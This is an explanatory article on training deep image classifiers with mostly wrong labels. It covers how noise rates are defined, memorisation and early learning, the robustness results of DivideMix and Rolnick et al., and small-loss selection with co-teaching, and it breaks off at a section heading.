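# Deep networks trained on extremely noisy image labels, and what the results show about weak supervision

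## Noisy image benchmarks and what "90 percent noise" means

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as cat, ship or truck. Most image classifiers today are deep neural networks, programs with a very large number of weights that are adjusted by training on labelled examples. Some of those labels are usually wrong, because they are collected cheaply from sources such as search engines, social media tags and hurried crowd workers. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) reports that surveys of real collections found between 8 and 38.5 percent of labels to be wrong.

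Research on learning with noisy labels studies how to train an accurate network when some of the training labels are wrong. In the standard experiment, researchers take a correctly labeled set of images, randomly corrupt a chosen share of the training labels, train a network on the result, and measure its accuracy on new images. By 2020 they were doing this at noise rates of 80 and 90 percent and reporting surprisingly high accuracies. *DivideMix* (Li, Socher and Hoi, 2020) reported 93.2 percent accuracy on ten classes after training on labels with "80 percent" noise. Researchers define the noise percentage in two different ways, and how surprising this result is depends on which definition is used.

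### The images and the loss

Most of these experiments use CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which are labelled subsets of a collection of 80 million tiny images (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. It has 50,000 training images, 5,000 per class, and 10,000 test images. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images and the same split but 100 classes, so each class has only 500 training images. These classes are grouped into 20 superclasses of five, such as "large carnivores", which contains bear, leopard, lion, tiger and wolf.

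Researchers corrupt the training labels but leave the test labels clean. A test accuracy of 93 percent therefore means that the network predicts the true label for 93 percent of test images, and a network can score far above the accuracy of its training labels.

For each picture the network outputs a probability for every class, and the probabilities add up to one. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the outputs fit the labels. The usual choice is cross-entropy. For a single image with label y it is

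loss = −log p(y),

where p(y) is the probability that the network gives to the class named by the label. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.61. The true class appears nowhere in this formula. If a picture shows a cat, the label is "truck", and the network gives "cat" 0.9 and "truck" 0.01, the loss is 4.61, and the next adjustment pushes the network towards "truck".

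### How labels go wrong

Song and colleagues describe label errors with a transition matrix, in which the entry in row i and column j is the probability that an image of class i carries the label j. If the matrix has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, every label is correct.

Suppose 40 percent of the cat images in CIFAR-10 are mislabeled. The errors might follow any of the patterns below, which use invented numbers.

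| Pattern | Labelled "cat" | Labelled "dog" | Each of the other eight labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric noise | 60% | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| Pair flipping | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Instance-dependent noise, sharp pictures | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| Instance-dependent noise, blurred pictures | 25% | 75% | 0% |

Under symmetric noise, every image has the same chance of being mislabeled, and the errors are spread evenly over the classes. Under class-dependent noise, also called asymmetric noise, the error probabilities depend on the true class but not on the individual image. For example, a dog is more likely to be labeled a cat than a fish. Pair flipping is the extreme version, in which each class is mislabeled as only one other class.

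Instance-dependent noise varies with the individual picture. If half the cats in the example are sharp and half are blurred, and three quarters of the blurred cats are labeled "dog", 40 percent of all cat labels can still be wrong. The cat row of the transition matrix is then identical to the row for pair flipping, so the matrix doesn't show that the errors are concentrated in the blurred pictures. A learner that predicts the most frequent label for each kind of picture will get the sharp cats right and the blurred cats wrong, however many pictures it trains on.

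The benchmarks differ in how closely they imitate real labelling mistakes. *Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) introduces pair flipping to simulate labellers who confuse very similar classes, but its matrix flips labels from each class to the next one in the numbering, and from the last class to the first. Since CIFAR-10 numbers its classes alphabetically, this rule relabels cats as deer and trucks as airplanes. *Mitigating Label Noise through Data Ambiguation* (2023) uses an older scheme with more plausible mistakes: trucks become automobiles, birds become airplanes, deer become horses, and cats and dogs trade places. Each of these flips happens with probability 0.4, but they affect only five of the ten classes, so "40 percent asymmetric noise" on CIFAR-10 leaves about 20 percent of all labels wrong.

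Another approach bases the label errors on a classifier's mistakes. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) trains a reference network, counts which classes it confuses, and makes those confusions more likely when corrupting labels. The resulting noise still depends only on the class, but human errors may depend on more than that. CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 relabelled by workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, contain such human errors. *Noisy Label Processing for Classification* (2024) points out that, unlike other real-world collections, they still have the correct label of every image for comparison.

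A model that labels data for another model also makes errors that depend on the input. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained small language models on true labels, used them to label new examples, and trained much larger models on those labels. The larger models became more accurate than their weak supervisors, a result called weak-to-strong generalization. Burns and colleagues measure it by the performance gap recovered, which is the student's gain over the supervisor divided by the gain the same student makes when trained on true labels. If the supervisor scores 60 percent, the student 70 and a student trained on true labels 80, the value is 0.5. The experiments stand in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves, so it matters how poor a supervisor can be. Wu and Sahai (2024), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via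 Benign Overfitting*, prove for an idealised linear model with two classes that a student can approach perfect accuracy while its supervisor approaches chance, provided there are enough weak labels. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, derive less hopeful bounds that tie the student's error to the supervisor's. Image networks that learn from labels only slightly better than chance may offer only limited support for the more hopeful view, because most of the image experiments use symmetric noise, which is independent of the input. Wu and Sahai deliberately exclude independent label noise as a more trivial case, because a student that cannot represent the errors has an easier task. How much of the image results would hold if the errors depended on the input is therefore an open question, and answering it fairly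 requires first establishing how noisy the image labels really were.

### Two conventions for one percentage

There are two ways to apply symmetric noise at a stated rate r to a dataset with K classes. Under the replacement convention, the experimenter redraws the labels of a share r of the training images uniformly from all K classes, so some of the redrawn labels are still correct. Under the exclusion convention, the experimenter draws only from the other K − 1 classes, so every redrawn label is wrong. Kim, Yim and colleagues (2019), in *NLNL*, call the two versions "symm-inc" and "symm-exc", for including and excluding the true label. They report that in their CIFAR-10 runs, nominal rates of 10, 30 and 50 percent under replacement leave 9, 27 and 45 percent of the labels wrong.

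The arithmetic for replacement is short. A label survives untouched with probability 1 − r, and a redrawn label is correct with probability 1/K. Hence

- the label is correct with probability 1 − r + r/K;
- the label names any particular wrong class with probability r/K.

The margin is the probability that a label is correct minus the probability of the most common wrong label. Here it is 1 − r, whatever the number of classes.

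| Classes | Stated rate, replacement | Correct labels | Each wrong class | Margin | Same noise, stated under exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 28% | 8% | 20 points | 72% |
| 10 | 90% | 19% | 9% | 10 points | 81% |
| 100 | 80% | 20.8% | 0.8% | 20 points | 79.2% |
| 100 | 90% | 10.9% | 0.9% | 10 points | 89.1% |

"90 percent noise" on CIFAR-10 therefore usually means that 19 percent of the labels are correct. *SSR* (Feng, Tzimiropoulos and Patras, 2021) states this figure for its own experiments. Of the 5,000 training images of cats, about 950 are labeled "cat" and about 450 are given each of the other nine labels. Most of the labels are wrong, but the correct label is still more than twice as common as any other. On CIFAR-100 it is twelve times as common as any single wrong label, but each class has only 500 images, so there are about 55 correct labels and four or five of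 each wrong one.

Under exclusion, however, 90 percent noise with ten classes leaves a label correct with probability 0.1 and divides the remaining 0.9 equally among the nine wrong classes, which also get 0.1 each. The margin is zero. Images of every class receive every label equally often, so the labels contain no information about the images, and no method can learn the classes from them. The exclusion rate equals the replacement rate multiplied by (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of classes. For ten classes, 90 percent under replacement equals 81 percent under exclusion. For 100 classes, the factor is 0.99, so the choice of convention hardly matters.

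When the correct label has a margin over the others, a network that finds what many pictures have in common can learn from labels that are useless individually. Suppose a network treats 500 cat pictures as the same kind of thing. Under 90 percent replacement noise, about 95 of them will be labeled "cat" and about 45 will have each other label. The lead of 50 is more than four times its typical random fluctuation of about 12, so a wrong label will almost never be the most common. With only 20 pictures, the expected lead is 2 and the typical fluctuation is slightly more than 2, so a wrong label will often be the most common. Under 90 percent exclusion noise, the expected lead is zero for any number of pictures.

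Li and colleagues tested DivideMix under both conventions. The method sets aside labels that look wrong and treats those images as unlabelled. On CIFAR-10 at "80 percent" noise, it scored 93.2 percent under replacement, where 28 percent of the labels were correct and the margin was 20 points. Under exclusion, it scored 79.8 percent, with 20 percent of the labels correct and a margin of 11 points. When ordered by margin, the results from their two tables follow nearly the same trend.

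| Noise on CIFAR-10 | Correct labels | Margin (points) | DivideMix test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, replacement | 82% | 80 | 96.1% |
| 20%, exclusion | 80% | 78 | 96.2% |
| 40%, exclusion | 60% | 56 | 94.9% |
| 50%, replacement | 55% | 50 | 94.6% |
| 60%, exclusion | 40% | 33 | 94.3% |
| 80%, replacement | 28% | 20 | 93.2% |
| 80%, exclusion | 20% | 11 | 79.8% |
| 90%, replacement | 19% | 10 | 76.0% |

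The replacement scores are best accuracies, meaning the highest clean-test accuracy of any epoch (one pass through the training images). Li and colleagues do not specify whether the exclusion scores are best or last. The difference between best and last accuracy cannot explain the drop at 80 percent, since accuracy at the end of training under replacement was still 92.9 percent. These results are from 2020, and Feng and colleagues reported better ones the following year. The table shows that losing correct labels lowers accuracy only a little until the margin is down to about 20 points, and much more after that. CIFAR-100 is a useful check because the two conventions produce almost the same labels there at 80 percent, and DivideMix scored 60.2 percent under replacement and 60.0 percent under exclusion.

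Mixing the conventions can create a false difference between methods. For two 2019 methods at "80 percent" noise on CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues list 86.8 percent accuracy for M-correction, tested under replacement, and 70.8 percent for Abstention, tested under exclusion, a gap of 16 points. Abstention is more fairly compared with M-correction at 90 percent replacement, where the margin is nearly the same and M-correction scored 69.1 percent. The networks also differed, so this does not establish that the methods are equally good, but most of the 16-point gap comes from the difference in label noise.

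Neither convention is standard. *Which Strategies Matter for Noisy Label Classification* (2020) found both in the earlier literature. *Mitigating Label Noise through Data Ambiguation* uses replacement, and *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images*, from May 2026, uses exclusion. The survey *Noisy Label Processing for Classification* defines both correctly in words but gives the exclusion formula, the rate divided by K − 1, for each of them. A noise rate is incomplete without its convention, and for ten classes at 80 percent noise or above, the omission can change the meaning of a result.

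The rate also means little without the type of noise. Pair flipping at 45 percent leaves 55 percent of the labels correct, compared with 19 percent under 90 percent replacement noise. But pair flipping puts all of a class's errors on one wrong class, so the correct label leads the most common wrong label by 10 points in both cases. Han and colleagues make the same comparison with five classes: the correct label leads by 10 points under 45 percent pair flipping and by 37.5 points under 50 percent symmetric noise with exclusion. The phrase "extremely noisy labels" in their title is fair for pair flipping even at 45 percent. When pair flipping exceeds 50 percent, the wrong label becomes the most common one, and no learner can tell from the labels alone which of the two is right.

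Similarly, the accuracy of weak supervisors' labels does not by itself determine what a student will learn from them. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) study students that predict numbers instead of classes and learn by a linear rule. They construct two cases in which the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student has an error of 3 in one case and 6 in the other. The outcome depends on whether the supervisors' largest errors are of a form that the student can reproduce.

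### How much noise the theory allows

*Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves that symmetric noise is harmless in principle as long as the labels carry some information. The paper extends an older two-class result to any number of classes K. It uses the exclusion convention and writes α for the probability that a label is wrong. If α is below (K − 1)/K, a classifier trained on the noisy labels approaches the lowest error any classifier could reach as the number of training images grows without limit. The threshold is 50 percent for two classes, 90 percent for ten and 99 percent for a hundred. Under the replacement convention it is always 100 percent, so the condition amounts to a positive margin.

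The proof rests on one line of algebra. Let p(k) be the probability that a given image truly belongs to class k, and let q(k) be the probability that its noisy label is k. Then

q(k) = α/(K − 1) + [1 − αK/(K − 1)] · p(k).

The term in square brackets is the margin. As long as it is positive, a larger p(k) means a larger q(k), so the most probable noisy label is also the most probable true class. For example, an ambiguous picture might be a cat with probability 0.7 and a dog with probability 0.3. Under 90 percent replacement noise on ten classes, its label is "cat" with probability 0.16, "dog" with probability 0.12, and each of the others with probability 0.09, so "cat" is still the most probable label. A classifier that learns these label probabilities and picks the largest therefore needs no correction for the noise and no knowledge of its rate.

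The guarantee requires symmetric noise, because class-dependent noise at unknown rates can change the ordering. It also requires a consistent classifier, meaning one whose estimated probabilities for the noisy labels converge, on average over images, to the true ones as the data grow. Priebe and colleagues take this property from earlier proofs about particular kinds of network. For networks with more weights than training images, those proofs require a suitable starting point, step size and number of training steps. The title of their paper is broader than the theorem, which covers only consistent networks.

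The theorem's least realistic assumption is an unlimited supply of images. It gives no rate of convergence, so we cannot tell from it whether 50,000 images are enough, or 50 million. The number needed rises steeply near the threshold. In the example of the ambiguous picture, a gap of 40 points between cat and dog shrinks to 4 points in the labels. The random error of a simple average falls with the square root of the number of examples, so detecting a gap one tenth as large takes about a hundred times as many examples. Deep networks may not follow that rule exactly, but the theorem does not rule out a similar increase. Other guarantees tolerate far less noise. Priebe and colleagues cite an earlier proof, for networks with a single hidden layer and early stopping, that tolerates a noise rate of only 1/(4(K − 1)) for K classes, which is 2.8 percent for ten classes.

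With a finite training set, a further difficulty is that memorising the noisy labels can lower the training loss far more than learning the true classes does. Under 90 percent replacement noise, a network that recognises every CIFAR-10 class perfectly and outputs the right label frequencies gives 0.19 to the true class and 0.09 to each of the others. Its average cross-entropy on the noisy labels is about 2.266, compared with 2.303 for a network that has learned nothing and outputs 0.1 for every class. Learning the true classes therefore lowers the loss by only about 0.04. A network that memorises each training label, including the wrong ones, can bring its training loss close to zero, but its outputs are then nothing like the label frequencies that the theorem requires.

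Priebe and colleagues found in experiments that, without any special method, accuracy on CIFAR-10 declined only slowly as the noise approached the 90 percent threshold. They did not enforce consistency, and take the result as a sign that the assumption may be stronger than necessary. But they trained for only ten epochs, compared with 300 for DivideMix, and a run that short may well end before a network memorises much.

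## What ordinary training does with mostly wrong labels

Ordinary training minimises cross-entropy on the noisy labels, with no correction for the noise. Given enough epochs, the network memorises its labels, even when they are unrelated to the images. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced every CIFAR-10 label with a random one and kept the training settings they had used for true labels. A small version of Inception, a convolutional image network, reached 100 percent accuracy on the random training labels and 9.8 percent on the test images, which is chance level for ten classes. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2 percent of the random labels. Fitting random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting true ones.

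Zhang and colleagues also corrupted only part of the CIFAR-10 labels, using the replacement convention. Their networks fitted the training labels perfectly at every noise level, and the test error rose steadily towards 90 percent as the noise approached 100 percent. At intermediate noise levels, the networks memorised the wrong labels but still classified test images better than chance. *Fisher Rank Inflation* (2026) reports the same pattern for ResNet-18, an 18-layer network of a type common in this field. Its training accuracy on the corrupted labels ends near 100 percent, while its accuracy on clean test images falls.

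Standard safeguards against overfitting do more to slow memorisation than to prevent it. When Zhang and colleagues added weight decay, a penalty on large weights, their version of the older network AlexNet could no longer fit random labels, but Inception still could. On ImageNet, Inception fitted 91 percent of random labels even with both weight decay and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training.

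### Common patterns before individual labels

Networks fit some labels faster than others. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, trained a network for one epoch from each of 100 random starting points and recorded which of 1,000 examples it got wrong. With real data, it got some examples right almost every time and others wrong almost every time. With random data, the examples differed much less in difficulty. Storing examples one by one would not explain why some were easier than others, so Arpit and colleagues concluded that the network was using patterns that many examples share.

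Arpit and colleagues then gave random labels to between 20 and 80 percent of the training images in CIFAR-10 and in MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits in ten classes. In each case, accuracy on held-out images peaked before the network had fitted most of its training labels, then fell. They also measured the share of images for which a tiny change to the pixels could change the network's answer. This share rose sharply as the network began to fit the wrong labels, a sign that the boundaries between classes were becoming more intricate to fit individual images.

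Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) give a more detailed timetable in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*. They trained a network with two hidden layers on MNIST for 200 epochs, with ten runs per noise rate, under the exclusion convention.

| Wrong labels | Best test accuracy | Epoch of the best | Epoch when half the wrong labels are memorised | Test accuracy after 200 epochs |
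|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 97.3% | 5.6 | 18 | 85.5% |
| 40% | 96.5% | 4.9 | 20 | 65.9% |
| 60% | 94.8% | 4.1 | 21 | 43.0% |
| 80% | 86.3% | 3.1 | 23 | 20.0% |

After five epochs at 80 percent noise, the network predicted the true class for 83 percent of the mislabelled training images and their assigned wrong label for at most 3 percent. By the end of training, it predicted the assigned wrong label for 96 percent of them. These are small networks on an easy dataset, and the timing may differ for harder images. If the timing were similar, the ten-epoch runs in which Priebe and colleagues saw accuracy decline slowly would have ended just as memorisation was starting.

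This order results from how the loss adjusts the network. For each image, cross-entropy pushes the output for the labelled class up by one minus its current probability, and pushes the output for every other class down by that class's current probability. Suppose a new network gives every class a probability of 0.1, and the 5,000 cats in CIFAR-10 have labels with 90 percent replacement noise. Since 19 percent of the cats carry the label "cat", the average push on the "cat" output is 0.19 − 0.1, or 0.09 upwards. For each other class it is 0.09 − 0.1, or 0.01 downwards. A weight that responds equally to all cats therefore receives a combined push of 450 towards "cat", whereas one cat mislabeled "truck" contributes a push of only 0.9 towards "truck", so the network quickly learns what the cats have in common.

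This shared push vanishes once the network gives cats a probability of 0.19 for "cat" and 0.09 for each other class, but the pushes from individual labels remain. The cat labelled "truck" still pushes "truck" up by 0.91, and the network can reduce that part of the loss only by responding to details that distinguish this picture from those of other cats. This memorisation takes longer because each picture needs its own adjustment.

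Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, prove that both stages occur in a much simpler model. Their data form two clusters in a high-dimensional space, and each label has a fixed probability, below one, of being replaced by the result of a coin flip. A linear classifier learns from these labels by gradient descent, taking repeated small steps that reduce the loss. At first the steps point roughly towards the correct boundary, because most labels are correct, and accuracy improves even on the wrongly labelled examples. As the classifier fits the correctly labelled examples, their influence on the steps shrinks and that of the wrongly labelled ones grows, until the classifier eventually memorises every wrong label.

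The proof requires tight clusters and fewer dimensions than examples, but not far fewer. At a replacement rate of 90 percent, for example, the number of dimensions must be between 55 and 100 percent of the number of examples. The proof holds for any replacement rate below 100 percent, although higher rates may require tighter clusters. So early learning is not limited to deep networks or images. But the proof only covers symmetric noise, where the correct label is in the majority everywhere.

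Early in training, the network learns whatever the labels of a class have in common, which need not be the correct answer. Baygorrea and Gomes also trained on MNIST with every label replaced by a wrong one. Images of each digit then received every label except the correct one, and test accuracy fell to 0.5 percent, far below chance. When they instead drew every label at random from all ten classes, test accuracy was 10.1 percent.

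Other evidence suggests that networks don't always fit correct labels first. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained two-layer networks on modular arithmetic, such as adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 113. At the start of training, the networks consistently fitted wrong labels slightly sooner than correct ones. In this task, two different sums with the same answer never share a number in the same position, so examples of one class don't resemble each other in any obvious way that the network could use. This lack of resemblance cannot be the whole explanation, because Liu and Lu found a similar order early in training when they used a three-layer network on MNIST.

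Both experiments used full-batch training, which averages over the entire training set at every step, whereas most image experiments use small random batches. Liu and Lu suggest that wrongly labelled examples can receive a larger push per example under full-batch training. Early learning is therefore better described as a regular finding in ordinary image training than as a law for every task and training method.

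### The cross-entropy baseline

The baseline that Li and colleagues trained for comparison with DivideMix shows how much early learning achieves on harder images. It was a version of ResNet-18, trained for 300 epochs with plain cross-entropy under the replacement convention. Their "last" figure is the average over the final ten epochs.

| Dataset and stated noise | Correct labels | Best accuracy | Last accuracy |
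|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% | 82% | 86.8% | 82.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 50% | 55% | 79.4% | 57.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 80% | 28% | 62.9% | 26.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 90% | 19% | 42.7% | 16.8% |
| CIFAR-100, 20% | 80.2% | 62.0% | 61.8% |
| CIFAR-100, 50% | 50.5% | 46.7% | 37.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 80% | 20.8% | 19.9% | 8.8% |
| CIFAR-100, 90% | 10.9% | 10.1% | 3.5% |

On CIFAR-10 with 90 percent noise, a network trained in the ordinary way reached 42.7 percent accuracy at its best epoch, more than twice the accuracy of its labels. By the end of training, it was slightly less accurate than the labels. CIFAR-100 has only about 55 correct labels per class at the same noise rate. Accuracy there peaked at 10.1 percent, compared with 1 percent for chance.

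The final accuracies on CIFAR-10 are within three points of the share of correct labels at every noise rate. The MNIST results of Baygorrea and Gomes also end close to that share, with 20.0 percent accuracy when 20 percent of labels are correct and 43.0 percent when 40 percent are. One possible explanation is that a network that has memorised its training set gives a new picture the label of the most similar training picture. If the two pictures belong to the same class, the network is right as often as the labels are. On CIFAR-100 the final accuracies are well below the share of correct labels, as this explanation would predict, because the most similar training picture is less likely to belong to the same class when there are 100 classes.

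Even at its best epoch, ordinary training also falls far short of the accuracy possible with these labels. On CIFAR-10 with the same 90 percent label noise, DivideMix reached 76.0 percent accuracy, 33 points above the baseline's best epoch. The baseline's low peak accuracy therefore comes largely from the training procedure rather than from a lack of information in the labels. Stopping early avoids the later collapse but does not close this gap, and knowing when to stop is hard without clean labels.

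Memorisation damages a network's answers more than its internal features. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026), in *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, trained several kinds of network on partly random labels and examined the hidden layers during training. For each class, they collected the hidden-layer values of all training images with that label, wrong labels included, and found the directions in which those values mostly varied. They then assigned each test image to the class whose directions fitted it best. In most networks, this classifier and the network improved together early in training. After the network's own accuracy peaked, it fell steeply, but the classifier's accuracy on the best hidden layer usually fell less and levelled off higher.

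Ketha and Ramaswamy used a simpler, linear version of the classifier to rewrite the weights of a network's final layer, which in many cases improved its accuracy without more training. Some of the recovered accuracy may have little to do with what the network had learned. At high noise rates on CIFAR-10, the classifier applied to the earliest layers of an untrained ResNet-18 beat the best accuracy the network itself reached during training. Much of the benefit apparently comes from pooling the labels of many images.

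Liu and Lu found a more striking case in their arithmetic networks. They trained the networks with 80 percent wrong labels, then kept only the strongest repeating pattern in each hidden unit's weights. The reduced network had nearly perfect test accuracy, so the original had learned the rule, but the exceptions it had memorised masked it. This method depends on knowing that solutions to modular addition take the form of waves, and there is no comparable formula for recognising cats.

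### Adding wrong labels without removing correct ones

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) reported a much more optimistic result in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*. They also used ordinary training, but kept every correct label and added randomly labelled examples to the training set. Adding labels drawn at random from all classes is equivalent to replacement noise in a larger dataset. With *a* random labels for each correct one, the equivalent replacement rate is *a*/(1 + *a*), and the margin is 1/(1 + *a*).

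| Dataset | Random labels per correct one | Equivalent replacement rate | Correct labels | Margin (points) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 99.0% | 10.9% | 1.0 | over 90% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 90.9% | 18.2% | 9.1 | over 85% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 83.3% | 16.8% | 16.7 | over 70% (top-5) |

Top-5 accuracy is the share of images whose true class is among the network's five most probable classes. The results are for the best network on each dataset. Larger networks generally tolerated more noise. On MNIST with 100 random labels per correct one, a four-layer convolutional network scored 91 percent, while a perceptron, which has no hidden layers, scored about 40 percent.

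Rolnick and colleagues' CIFAR-10 result has almost the same margin as Li and colleagues' baseline at 90 percent noise, 9.1 points against 10, but twice the accuracy. With 90 percent of its 50,000 labels replaced at random, the baseline had about 9,500 correct labels, 5,000 that were left unchanged and 4,500 that were correct by chance. Rolnick and colleagues' network had 50,000 labels that were guaranteed to be correct and 500,000 random ones, of which about 50,000 were also correct by chance, so it had more than ten times as many correct labels. Their network was also much deeper, with 101 layers, and they chose the best of several learning rates (step sizes) at each noise level, so the extra labels may not account for the whole difference in accuracy.

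Rolnick and colleagues needed 550,000 training images, more than CIFAR-10 has, so they used each image about eleven times, once with its correct label and otherwise with a random one. On average, a cat picture would have two "cat" labels and one of each other label, so a vote among its copies favours the correct label, but only weakly. With exactly ten random labels per image and ties broken at random, the correct label wins about 27 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for a single label picked from the eleven. The network therefore still has to pool labels across many images.

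Reuse also changes what a network can memorise. If the same picture appears with eleven conflicting labels, the network cannot fit them all, because it gives identical copies the same answer. The best it can do is output the frequencies of the picture's labels, and on average the true class is the most frequent. In the standard benchmark, each picture has only one label, so a network can fit a wrong label completely.

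Rolnick and colleagues tested whether reusing images mattered. They took 2,500 correctly labelled MNIST images and added random labels either to copies of those images or to other MNIST images that they used only once. The results were essentially identical, which is good evidence that their MNIST results do not depend on repetition. But the remaining 57,500 training images allow at most 23 unrepeated random labels per correct one, well short of 100, and the digits are easy enough that a network learns them in a few epochs. The researchers could not run the same check on CIFAR-10 because all 50,000 images were already in use, so repetition may have helped more there.

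In another CIFAR-10 experiment, the randomly labelled pictures came from outside the dataset. Random labels on CIFAR-100 pictures lowered accuracy only about half as much as random labels on CIFAR-10 pictures, and random labels on images of pure static did not lower it. This fits the account of shared patterns above, in which a wrong label does the most harm when its picture resembles those the network has to classify.

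### How many correct labels are enough

Tolerance for noise depended on dataset size. To reach 90 percent accuracy on MNIST, Rolnick and colleagues needed about 2,000 correct labels when each came with 10 random labels, and about 10,000 when each came with 50. Over the range they tested, the number of correct labels needed grew slightly faster than the noise ratio. Adding data beyond that number improved accuracy very little.

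The total number of labels grew much faster, by a factor of 23, from 22,000 to 510,000. The margin shrank by a factor of 4.6, from 9.1 points to 2.0, and the square of 4.6 is about 21. This agrees well with the rule for simple averages, in which the number of examples needed grows with the inverse square of the margin, though two points from one easy dataset cannot establish a law. The theorem of Priebe and colleagues guarantees success at any positive margin given unlimited data, and this experiment gives some idea of how much data is needed in practice. In the standard CIFAR benchmarks the number of images is fixed, so higher noise both shrinks the margin and removes correct labels.

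Rolnick and colleagues explain the robustness by what happens within a batch, the group of examples that the network averages over in one training step. In their usual batch of 128 examples, with 10 random labels per correct one, about 12 examples have labels guaranteed to be correct and 116 have random ones. The effects of the random labels on the network's weights roughly cancel, while those of the correct labels add up, so noise acts like a reduction in batch size. Two results support this explanation. Larger batches made a small network on MNIST more robust, across sizes from 32 to 256. On CIFAR-10, lower learning rates also worked better as the noise increased, as they usually do with smaller batches.

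They also simulated a batch of unlimited size. In such a batch, the random labels contribute exactly their average effect, so one can write that effect into the loss and train on correct labels alone. Up to a constant factor, with K classes and a random labels per correct one, the noisy loss function for one image is

loss = −log p(true class) − (a/K) · [log p(1) + log p(2) + … + log p(K)].

The first term rewards a high probability for the true class, and the second rewards equal probabilities for all classes. With ten classes and a = 10, the loss is lowest when the true class gets 2/11 and every other class gets 1/11, so the true class is still the most probable. When Rolnick and colleagues trained with this loss, accuracy did not decline as they increased a. They conclude that noise in very large batches weakens the correct signal without changing its direction.

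This explains why individual steps can point the right way despite the noise, but not why a network would avoid memorising. The noisy loss function contains no individual wrong labels to memorise, whereas in a real training set the same wrong label returns in every epoch and pushes in the same direction each time. Larger batches make each step less erratic, but they do not remove this repeated push. In Liu and Lu's experiments, where each batch was the whole training set, the wrong labels were the ones the networks fitted sooner. Only more labels make the average itself more reliable.

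Rolnick and colleagues also tried errors that favour particular classes. They trained on MNIST with 20 random labels per correct one and gradually made one wrong label more common for each digit, until it was as frequent as the correct label. The favoured errors were the digits that a network most often confuses with the true one, those it least often confuses with it, or digits in random order. In all three cases, accuracy stayed close to the result for symmetric noise until the most common wrong label was about as frequent as the correct one, and then it dropped. Favouring easily confused digits did slightly less harm than favouring random ones.

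The errors therefore don't have to be evenly spread, as long as the margin is positive. But in these tests the wrong label depended only on the true class, so every picture of a given digit had the same margin. When errors depend on the picture, a class can have a positive margin overall while some of its pictures have a negative one, such as the blurred cats in the earlier example, most of which are labelled "dog". The labels for those pictures are already past the point at which accuracy dropped on MNIST, and the network would learn to label them "dog" early in training.

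## Choosing examples by small loss: co-teaching and its relatives

Early in training, a network predicts the true class for many mislabelled images, so a high loss is a hint that the label is wrong. Small-loss selection treats the examples with the lowest loss as correctly labelled and trains only on those. *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (2026) describes the rule as widely adopted.

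The argument for choosing examples by small loss is that networks fit correct labels before wrong ones, so correct labels have lower losses early in training. If so, the lowest-loss examples are mostly labeled correctly, and a network trained only on them gets a smaller share of wrong labels than the full dataset contains.

Selecting examples by small loss can work even when the gap in loss between correct and wrong labels is small. Under 90 percent replacement noise on CIFAR-10, a network that has learned the classes but memorised nothing has a loss of 1.66 (−log 0.19) on a correct label and 2.41 (−log 0.09) on a wrong one. Both are high, but a method that only ranks examples by loss would separate them perfectly. Real networks confuse some classes at this stage, so the two groups overlap. The gap also closes once the network memorises the wrong labels.

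### From one network to two

*MentorNet* (2017) uses an extra network to learn a curriculum, a rule for which examples the main network should train on and when. Han and colleagues explain that without clean validation data, it has to use a predefined curriculum instead. In this "self-paced" version, a single network ranks the examples by its own loss and trains on those with the lowest loss.

Mistakes in self-selection reinforce themselves. If the network wrongly keeps a cat labelled "truck", training on that label lowers the example's loss, which makes the network more likely to keep it next time. A correctly labelled example that the network leaves out doesn't get this reduction in loss.

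Co-teaching trains two networks, A and B, with the same design but different random starting weights. For each batch of 128 images:

1. Both networks compute the loss of every image in the batch.
2. Each network picks the share R(T) of the batch on which its own loss is lowest.
3. A updates its weights on the images that B picked, and B updates on the images that A picked.

The share depends on the epoch T:

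R(T) = 1 − τ · min(T/T_k, 1),

where τ is the share of examples that the method eventually drops and T_k is the number of epochs it takes to get there. Han and colleagues set T_k to 10 and τ to the noise rate, which they assume is known. At 50 percent noise, the networks keep three quarters of each batch in epoch 5 and half of it, 64 images, from epoch 10 onwards. They can safely use nearly everything at the start because they have not yet memorised any labels.

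The exchange slows the build-up of errors. If A wrongly picks the cat labelled "truck", B trains on it, so A's loss on that image does not fall directly. A trains on the image only if B then picks it too. Han and colleagues expect the networks to make different mistakes, because they started from different weights, and so to filter out some of each other's. Errors can still build up, because training on the image lowers B's loss on it and makes B more likely to pick it.

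### Results at 50 percent noise

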